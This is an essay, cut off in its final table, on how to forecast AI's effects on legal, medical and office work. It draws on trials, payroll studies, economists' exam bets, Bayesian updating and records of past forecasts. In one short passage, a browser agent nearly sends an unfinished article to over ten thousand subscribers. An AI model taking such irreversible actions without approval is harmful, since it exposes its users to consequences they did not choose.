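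These trials add a human user to a set task, but they have no real client or opponent, and students aren't practicing lawyers. The most visible evidence from real practice is mistakes in court filings. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Cases like this show that AI can invent sources and that some lawyers don't check them. But they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. For example, 1,000 bad filings would be a rate of 1% if lawyers had used AI for 100,000 filings, but 0.1% if they had used it for a million. Courts also miss some errors, and newer tools that look up their sources should make fewer.

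### Why practice differs from the test

One cause is that someone does part of the work before a test begins. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". A doctor normally interviews the patient, identifies the main problem and turns the story into a clear description of a case. An exam question starts from that description. Lawyers likewise have to find out what happened before they apply the law. The gap should be smaller when a professional prepares the input, as at Penda, where the model read a clinician's notes. A forecaster should therefore ask who will describe the problem to the AI, and lower the forecast most if that person doesn't know what matters.

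Another cause is that people don't always accept good advice. A simple formula gives the accuracy of a person with AI:

assisted accuracy = h + g × u − d × m

Here h is the person's accuracy when working alone. g is the share of cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right, and u is the share of those cases where the person accepts the AI's answer. d is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and m is the share of those cases where the AI misleads the person.

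Suppose a doctor is right 40% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then g is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and d is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. A doctor who always recognized the better answer would be right 88% of the time, more often than the AI. With roughly the rates from the kidney trial (48% for u and 1.5% for m), the doctor would be right about 63% of the time. A better model would raise g, but the doctor's accuracy would rise only about half as much unless u also rose. Training may help raise u. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model, compared with 42.6% for doctors without one.

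Tests also leave out standards that people in the job take for granted. SWE-bench Verified checks whether a fix works, but a maintainer also wants code that others can read and that follows the project's habits. Agents might meet these standards if someone wrote them down, so this kind of gap can close quickly once an employer explains what it wants.

A test's standards can also make AI look worse than it is. A widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The figure came from many variants of just four written cases. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the basic version of the same cases. The models underestimated the urgency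 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they could answer in their own words. But in all of those "errors" the models advised seeing a doctor the same day, and the scale had no option between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

In an earlier experiment with an asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models got 0% to 24% right when they had to pick a letter, and 100% when they could write freely. But across all 60 cases in the later study, free answers scored slightly lower than the original format, at 78.7% compared with 81.8%. Forecasters therefore can't correct for the answer format with a fixed discount, and need to see what the model advised.

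The last major cause is the time it takes to check the AI's output. At Penda, the median visit took 11 minutes with or without AI, because a clinician only had to read a short alert. A developer who receives a long piece of code has to understand all of it before accepting it. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and users can't tell which answers are wrong, they have to check all of them. The same error rate requires much less checking when mistakes are obvious or harmless.

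### From useful tools to jobs and pay

Even a tool that saves time may not change employment or wages. The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accounting, law, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't:

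effect = (change in adopters' pay) − (change in non-adopters' pay)

The same calculation works for hours worked. This method removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general rise in wages. The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits.

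The small time savings help to explain this. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3% of working time. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. If 15% of the saved time had become shorter hours, hours would have fallen by only 0.45%, too little for the study to detect. But at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Some adopters also moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect the average.

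Newer US data show a clearer change, but mainly among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and groups occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at the firms covered rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall, up from 15% in July 2025, came mostly from less hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help with their own work.

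Even a shortfall this large can barely affect total employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, and the two most exposed groups of occupations made up 66% of jobs across all ages. If young workers were spread across occupations in the same way as all workers, the missing jobs would be 0.074 × 0.66 × 0.19, or about 0.9% of the total.

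Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. The decline is smaller when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. But it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged AI use. However, a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a sharp fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's survey measures AI use more directly than the job postings behind the US study, but their records stop in December 2024. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. For now, the decline is modest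 evidence that AI is replacing some entry-level work.

Productivity figures have not changed much either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the US economy. In May 2026, seven gave no evidence of it, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. One of the strong signs was the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, but that had been rising for a long time. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain, had not departed from recent levels. If the gains were as small as in Denmark, we wouldn't expect it to. If a quarter of all workers saved 3% of their time and used it as productively as the rest, output would see a one-time rise of 0.75%, which is hard to see in annual figures.

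So these data are weak evidence against capability. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 gave a 60% chance that chatbots could already do a quarter of office work to a usable standard. Firms need time to buy tools, reorganize work and decide what to do with the time saved, so the forecaster might have put the probability of no visible effect on pay within two years at 80% if chatbots had this ability and 95% if they did not. The Danish result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and lowers the forecast only to about 56%. It is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than anything the Danish workers used.

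The evidence would be stronger if the effects stayed small for years after most firms had adopted capable tools, because slow adoption could no longer explain the small effects. It is already strong evidence against some employment forecasts. Any 2023 forecast that AI would eliminate a fifth of all jobs in the most exposed occupations by mid-2026 was wrong, at least for ADP's clients, whose employment in those occupations grew.

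## Learning from informal trials of a task

Field trials and payroll studies take years, but anyone can give an AI system a task and judge the result within an hour. Many people base their view of AI on a few informal trials like this. In early 2023, two economists published GPT-4's answers to their own exams. One gave the model an A, and the other gave it almost no marks.

### Bryan Caplan's midterm

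Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, kept hearing from friends that AI already did better at economics than most students. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT the midterm from his latest labor economics course. The exam had six true-or-false questions, graded mostly on a short explanation, and two longer questions. Caplan had predicted a C-. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports that it scored 31 out of 100. ChatGPT had, for example, confused absolute with comparative advantage and missed that licensing car mechanics raises their wages by reducing their supply.

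ChatGPT's D was fair evidence that it was worse at economics than most of Caplan's students. But Caplan also drew a conclusion about future models. In *AI Bet!*, he argued that at least 95% of new technologies badly overpromise, and he bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair.

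OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later, and a reader gave it the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had thought a C plausible for 2023, a B within three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029.

Caplan had posted the questions and his model answers online, so he suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on them. Friends assured him that its training data was no newer than ChatGPT's, but he checked by giving it a midterm it could not have memorized, from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

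The grading was less certain, because Caplan knew he was marking an AI. One reader complained that he had marked down an answer about universal basic income for disagreeing with his politics. But such a bias would have lowered GPT-4's score, so it doesn't cast doubt on the A.

Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, gave GPT-4 the original exam in a separate run and graded it 66 himself. His total is seven points below Caplan's, but the differences on individual questions add up to 31 points and mostly cancel out. On a question about why people stay in education, GPT-4 answered "True" in Barnett's run and got 10 out of 10, but it answered "False" in Caplan's and got 4. The mark for a single answer can therefore change a lot with the run and the grader. The A is more reliable, since both totals were above the 60 points it required.

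The bet is still open, and Caplan does not appear to have conceded. In 2023 he gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. A prediction market put his chance at 7% in early 2025, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page about a different bet. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) notes that he had made more than 20 public bets without losing any. But models have improved so much since GPT-4 that he will very probably lose this one.

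Caplan changed his mind less about the economy than about exams. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said he now expected larger economic effects sooner, but that ten times his earlier estimate might still not be huge. He noted that telephones took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe. He has also bet GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky that AI will not dramatically change the world economy by 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Losing the exam bet is consistent with still holding this view.

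### Steven Landsburg's exam

In April 2023 Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, gave ChatGPT nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. It scored 0 out of 90 (The Big Questions, *ChatGPT fails economics*, 2023). Readers of the blog post suggested trying GPT-4, which had done well for Caplan, and one of them ran the questions on it for him. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90, and Landsburg concluded that his students could stop worrying about AI overtaking them "anytime soon" (Landsburg, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, 2023).

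In one question, a buyer who likes apples and pears equally and cares about society's gain must choose between an apple from a monopolist and a pear from a competitive industry, at the same price. GPT-4 knew the textbook lesson that competitive markets are efficient and monopolies are not, but wrongly concluded that the buyer should choose the pear. A monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple, so at equal prices the apple uses fewer resources.

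One question on the exam was flawed. It asked how many families would leave a town if its grocery stores merged, but Landsburg left out a fact that he had given his students. His answer also used a grocery price of $4, which he later corrected to $7.50. At the corrected price, all 20 families should leave, not four as he had answered. But GPT-4 also made a basic error on that question, and its score with the question removed would have been 4 out of 80.

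GPT-4 scored 82% on Caplan's new exam and 4% on Landsburg's. Many of Caplan's questions asked for a standard idea or an author's argument. GPT-4 got full marks on one about an argument of Landsburg's. Landsburg wrote questions for which the familiar answer is often wrong. Together the results suggest that GPT-4 could explain undergraduate economics but could not be trusted to apply it to an unfamiliar problem. Someone who had seen only one of the results would probably have formed a much more extreme view.

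### Why failures go out of date

A failed trial is evidence about one model in one setup, and the next model may be much better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that next year's best agent will draft wills well enough for a small law firm, and then this year's agent fails a test. Before the test, the forecaster might have given this year's agent an 80% chance of failing if next year's will be good enough, and a 95% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so the forecast drops only to about 27%.

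Caplan relied on how often new technologies disappoint. One reader objected that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time and still miss every technology that transforms the economy. Barnett looked at the rate of progress instead. Ten years earlier, AI could hardly give a coherent answer to an economics question, so he saw the D as a sign of rapid improvement.

Landsburg's grading would have hidden that improvement. The marks he gave rose only from 0 to 4 out of 90 between ChatGPT and GPT-4, while Caplan's rose from 31 to 73 out of 100. Landsburg gave almost nothing for partial progress. He accepted GPT-4's calculation of an amusement park's profit, for instance, but gave it no marks because students should know how to do that before taking the course. This is a defensible way to grade students, but it makes a trial much less useful for predicting when AI will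 pass.

Three and a half years later, some economists hold a very different view. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council did then. This is his judgment, not the result of a trial, and many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. But it would be hard to find a former head of the Council who said this in 2023.

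Successes usually last longer, because later models can normally do what earlier ones could, although a single success may have been luck.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

Anson Ho's February 2026 trial at Epoch AI is more useful to forecasters than either exam because he used tasks from his own work and attached dates to his predictions. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, about as much effort as he would make on a normal working day. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

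| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
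| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | The main text reached Substack, but with made-up footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The economic model has more than 40 parameters and is hard to solve reliably. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quickly built a good-looking site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems and introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather start again.

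Moving the finished article takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. Claude's browser extension could not copy the whole text, and at one point began reading it from screenshots. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, did better, but its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished post to more than ten thousand subscribers. An average score for the task would not reflect that risk.

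Ho expected AI to improve more slowly at writing than at coding, although he finds the writing task easier himself. Good writing is harder to measure, and developers have less to gain from improving it. He estimated that the United States has about 1.7 million software jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports the nearest evidence, a November test of other tasks from Epoch's regular work in which none of six models met the employee standard. This result fits Ho's low forecasts for 2026, but it doesn't show whether a current agent could rebuild the web interface.

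Ho took METR's time horizon to be about six hours and expected it to double twice during the year, to about 24 hours. That was too cautious, as the best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. He guessed that the web interface would take a person several days, so the best models may now be able to complete it, and a forecaster should put the probability above his original 10%.

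Even a full set of results would be weak evidence of how good a forecaster Ho is. If the three outcomes are independent, his forecasts imply a 77% chance that AI fails all three tasks in 2026 (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9). Someone who gave AI an even chance on each task would have put that at 12.5%. Three failures are therefore about six times as likely under Ho's forecasts as under that person's, but they would hardly distinguish him from someone who gave AI a 2% chance on each task. His forecasts for later dates matter more, but they can't be checked yet.

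Ho does not expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. For example, if AI became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He warns that people who reduce a job to one task and then predict when AI will do that task will usually predict automation too early.

### How much a few tries can show

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how often an AI succeeds at a task, and treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After s successes in n tries, the expected success rate is:

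(s + 1) / (n + 2)

One success in one try gives an estimated success rate of two thirds, and one failure gives one third. Both estimates are very uncertain. After one success, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 16% to 99%.

The same method applies to Caplan's bet. The Guardian's interviewer told him that an AI had already got A's on five of his six exams, but GPT-4 had taken only two of them. It got A's on both, which gave it an expected 75% chance of an A on the next exam and a 58% chance of at least five A's on six new exams. Caplan was therefore right not to concede immediately, but his main risk was that Barnett had almost six more years to find a better model.

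A forecaster usually knows something before the trial, and can include it as if it came from earlier tries:

(s + a) / (n + a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of imagined earlier successes and failures. With a = 1 and b = 5, the starting estimate is 17%, close to the best result on the Remote Labor Index. One success would raise it to 29%, or one failure would lower it to 14%. With so few tries, the estimate depends more on the choice of starting point than on the result.

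Showing that an AI is reliable takes far more evidence. If its true failure rate is f, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that f is below some limit, a forecaster needs a run of successes long enough that an AI failing at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it. That takes 29 successes in a row for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. A single failure raises the number of attempts needed for the 1% limit to about 470. A personal trial is unlikely to be that large, so it can show that an agent is unreliable but not that it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

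These formulas also assume that the tries are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed. If an agent always succeeds on 70% of a firm's wills and always fails on the rest, ten runs on a single will, chosen at random, have a 70% chance of all succeeding. The formula would then give an expected success rate of 92%, far above the true 70%. Running the agent once on each of ten different wills would be a much better test.

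### Which results people post

Most people learn from other people's trials rather than their own, and they hear mostly about the surprising ones. In an early 2026 essay described in the newsletter Tangle, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that AI now did essentially all his programming. By contrast, an economist writing for Econlib took up Tyler Cowen's challenge to stump OpenAI's o1 model. Even after many hints, the model described a market as being in equilibrium although the quantity demanded had fallen and the quantity supplied had risen. The economist acknowledged that it might have been the wrong AI or an unusually tricky question. Both accounts may be accurate, but neither gives a success rate, and people who set out to stump a model keep looking until they find a failure.

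If p is the true success rate, and people post a share x of successes and a share y of failures, then:

share of posts that show a success = p × x / (p × x + (1 − p) × y)

Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time, and people post 10% of its successes because they are impressive but only 1% of its failures. About 71% of the posts will show a success. Now suppose another agent succeeds 90% of the time, so its failures are the surprising results and people post them at ten times the rate of its successes. Only about 47% of the posts about this agent will show a success, so someone who judged by the posts would choose the worse agent.

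Caplan suspected AI enthusiasts of showing only the best output. Such selection can have a large effect even when one person makes all the attempts. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so a user who tries ten times and posts only the best attempt will usually post a success. The bet's terms prevent this by allowing only one attempt at each exam.

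When millions of people try a model, someone will post a remarkable success whether the model succeeds on 5% of attempts or 50%. The post is therefore almost no evidence about reliability. It can still be strong evidence that AI can do the task once, if the full record is available and nobody helped the model.

### How to run a useful trial

Ho suggests that people in other occupations pick three tasks they do regularly, give an AI a short time to attempt them, and record where it fails and when they expect it to succeed. With a few additions, the small law firm from the earlier examples could run a much more informative version of this trial, as follows.

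1. Choose the tasks before trying any of them. The firm could take the last ten wills it drafted, which prevents anyone from picking the easiest or the most awkward cases.
2. Write down the standard. A draft might pass if a lawyer would send it to the client after at most 15 minutes of corrections. The firm should also list the main parts of a good will and mark each one separately, so that progress shows up before the first pass.
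3. Write down a forecast of how many drafts will pass, both for an agent good enough to use and for one that isn't. These two numbers give the likelihood ratio for the result.
4. Use the setup that the firm would use in practice, and record the model, the instructions, the cost and the time spent on checking.
5. Run all ten and count every result. If possible, mix in drafts by the firm's lawyers and have someone grade them without knowing who wrote which. If there is time for more runs, new wills are more useful than repeats.
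6. Keep the files and answers private. Clients expect this anyway, and it keeps the test usable. Caplan needed a new exam partly because he had posted the old one.
7. Rerun the same files with the same standard on each major new model.

Some journalists already do the last step. In Platformer's *replacing casey with claude*, a reporter who had tested AI on part of the newsletter tried again with Claude Fable 5, this time using an agent that imitated the newsletter's founder.

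If eight of the ten wills pass, the formula for a uniform prior gives an expected success rate of 75%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 94%. If the next model passes all ten, that is only weak evidence of improvement, because only two results changed. If the models were equally good, both changes would favor the new model a quarter of the time by chance. The marks for each part of the will and the time lawyers spent on corrections would show more clearly whether the new model is better.

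## How forecasters weigh benchmarks, and how well they have done

People who have seen the same benchmark scores give dates decades apart for when AI will do most legal or office work. They can't test this directly, the way a law firm can test an agent on ten wills to see whether its drafts are acceptable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median AI expert gave 2050 as the date when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The two definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each group uses benchmark scores to forecast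 what work AI will do.

### What the main positions hold

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from trends in capability. It expects AI to automate AI research, which would make AI improve much faster. On this view, slow adoption in law or medicine delays the effects there but hardly slows the technology, because the companies that develop AI are also the most eager to use it. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters with a median date of 2030 for human-level AI were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, and says this would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030.

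The caution is justified, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. Accurate predictions of the scores are therefore almost no evidence about which date is right (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress toward replacing workers, so both could predict the same scores. The AI Futures Project's dates should move later if scores on tests of AI research plateau for a long time, or if agents master those tests but research at AI companies does not speed up.

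Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose objection to professional exams came up earlier, take a very different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting those products adopted. Adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Wan and colleagues cite the essay when they say that impact depends on organizational and regulatory factors as well as on capabilities.

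Another high score on a legal benchmark should barely change this forecast. Fast adoption would be strong evidence against it, for example if courts, banks and hospitals let agents act without review within a year or two of the agents becoming good enough. A sharp rise in productivity across many industries at once would also count against it.

Some researchers at Epoch AI want to test AI directly on work that somebody needs done, though they disagree about how badly benchmarks have misled people. One such benchmark, GPQA, is a set of graduate-level science problems that are hard to solve even with a web search. On Epoch AI's podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer these questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than the world saw when models reached 50%. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, replied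 that people had expected too much of the test. A good GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions, but it is weak evidence of how much that helps a working scientist.

They had a similar exchange about GDPval. Adamczewski thinks it failed as a leading indicator of automation, since productivity statistics don't reflect the scores. Burnham thinks it would have been foolish to expect high scores to lead to automation, because the tasks come with all the necessary documents. He likens them to fixing a small bug, a comparison he borrows from Florian Brand, who worked with Epoch on a report about such benchmarks. Fixing a small bug is also a self-contained task, and AI that does it well has changed how software engineers spend their day without replacing them. AI that scores well on GDPval could have the same effect on other office workers.

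Burnham's test is to spend half a day trying to get an AI system to do a task that someone wants done now. If the system fails, the task can become a benchmark. He also suggests keeping two very different tests hidden, such as routine office work and new video games, to see whether scores on both rise together. If they do, this group should trust general scores more. The group should change its forecasts most if agents begin to finish an employer's ordinary tasks to the employer's standard.

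The economist Daron Acemoglu starts from the share of work that AI affects and the money it saves there. In its simplest form, his method multiplies the two:

productivity gain = share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Acemoglu's 2024 result as about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7% over a decade. With an average cost saving of 15%, for example, AI would have to affect only about 5% of the economy's work to produce that gain. The figure is low because Acemoglu judged most tasks exposed to AI to be of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both.

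The estimate depends heavily on these inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used broader estimates of what GPT-4 could do with added software and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, up to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. The method also leaves out AI that speeds up research or creates new products, so it is better at estimating the gains from doing existing work more cheaply than at forecasting an economy that AI has transformed. The estimate should rise if field trials find larger savings, or if agents become reliable at tasks that Acemoglu excluded. Wan and colleagues contrast his estimate, a total GDP gain of 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could enable growth of 10% to 20% a year. Ten years of 10% growth would make the economy 2.6 times as large.

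### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast for the best MATH score in mid-2022 was about 13%, and the actual best was about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from geopolitical tournaments) underestimated progress in the contest, which ran until 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

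The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
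| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but only slightly more strongly than a single result would, because the same few models produced most of the surprises. On each question, the ratio between the columns is between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the results were independent.

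The forecasters expected far more progress than occurred in hydrogen made with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individuals nor the median forecast, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, beat a formula that extended the current trend. This result gives some support to the AI Futures Project's way of predicting scores, although the formula did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

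AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran the survey in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that it had 421 respondents and was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. It asked for the best scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
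|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two were only slightly above. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below the median, there would be about a 19% chance of at least four falling above it, so the survey shows no clear bias. The only large underestimate was for Cybench. Some respondents had not looked at the trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

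OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. About two thirds of the respondents on the final leaderboard answered after that, which helped them because a rise from 24% to 40% is much easier to predict than a rise from 2% to 40%. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks another model might have scored higher.

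Respondents were less accurate about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise in the rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and only 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that models would give people without expert training much useful help with such weapons.

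Staff of the AI Futures Project did well overall, with Jonas Vollmer placing 10th of 413 forecasters and Thomas Larsen 16th. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench and Larsen on RE-Bench, and both had forecast scores that were too high. Someone who extrapolates trends can therefore beat most other forecasters and still overshoot on a particular test.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later, but events have already overtaken several of them:

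| Question | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 97.6% on its hardest tier by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% chance | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, in November 2026 |

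The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the latest set of problems. A reader commented that this set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none more than one. With five successes in 15, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' forecast of 14%. Forecasting questions about record scores also tend to resolve high, because the luckiest result on a small test becomes the record.

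The time-horizon forecast is harder to excuse. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time, and before it closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had doubled that in METR's tests. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The best models' time horizon at 50% success is now about 40 hours. If their horizon at 80% is still about a fifth of that, as it was on METR's original tasks, AI has already reached eight hours.

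The panel's FrontierMath question covered the three easier tiers. QbitAI reported the score on the harder fourth tier in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), so AI has very probably passed 75% on the easier three, more than four years early. The median expert gave an event like the Riemann hypothesis result a 60% chance, so the result doesn't show that this forecast was wrong. But it counts heavily against the quarter of experts who gave such an event less than 30%.

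Forecasters in the early contests and LEAP's experts therefore underestimated benchmark progress, but AI Digest's respondents did not. The main reason may be that AI Digest recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter, so its respondents probably followed AI news closely, and many expected rapid progress. A forecaster could reasonably raise a general panel's median slightly but keep the median from a group that follows AI closely unchanged.

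The independent results are too few to show how large that correction should be. Both early contests included MATH, so the same surprise is counted twice. People also tend to write forecasting questions about benchmarks whose scores they expect to change.

The tests also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems' results on two versions of METR's time-horizon measure. On a logarithmic scale, the newer results rose 1.206 times as fast as the older ones. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a 16-fold increase to a 28-fold one. A forecast fitted to the old version could look too cautious when judged against the new one, even if progress had stayed on trend.

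### Forecasts of revenue, adoption and employment

Far fewer economic forecasts have resolved. AI Digest's survey included two questions about AI's place in the wider world, and the median forecast was too high on one and too low on the other.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
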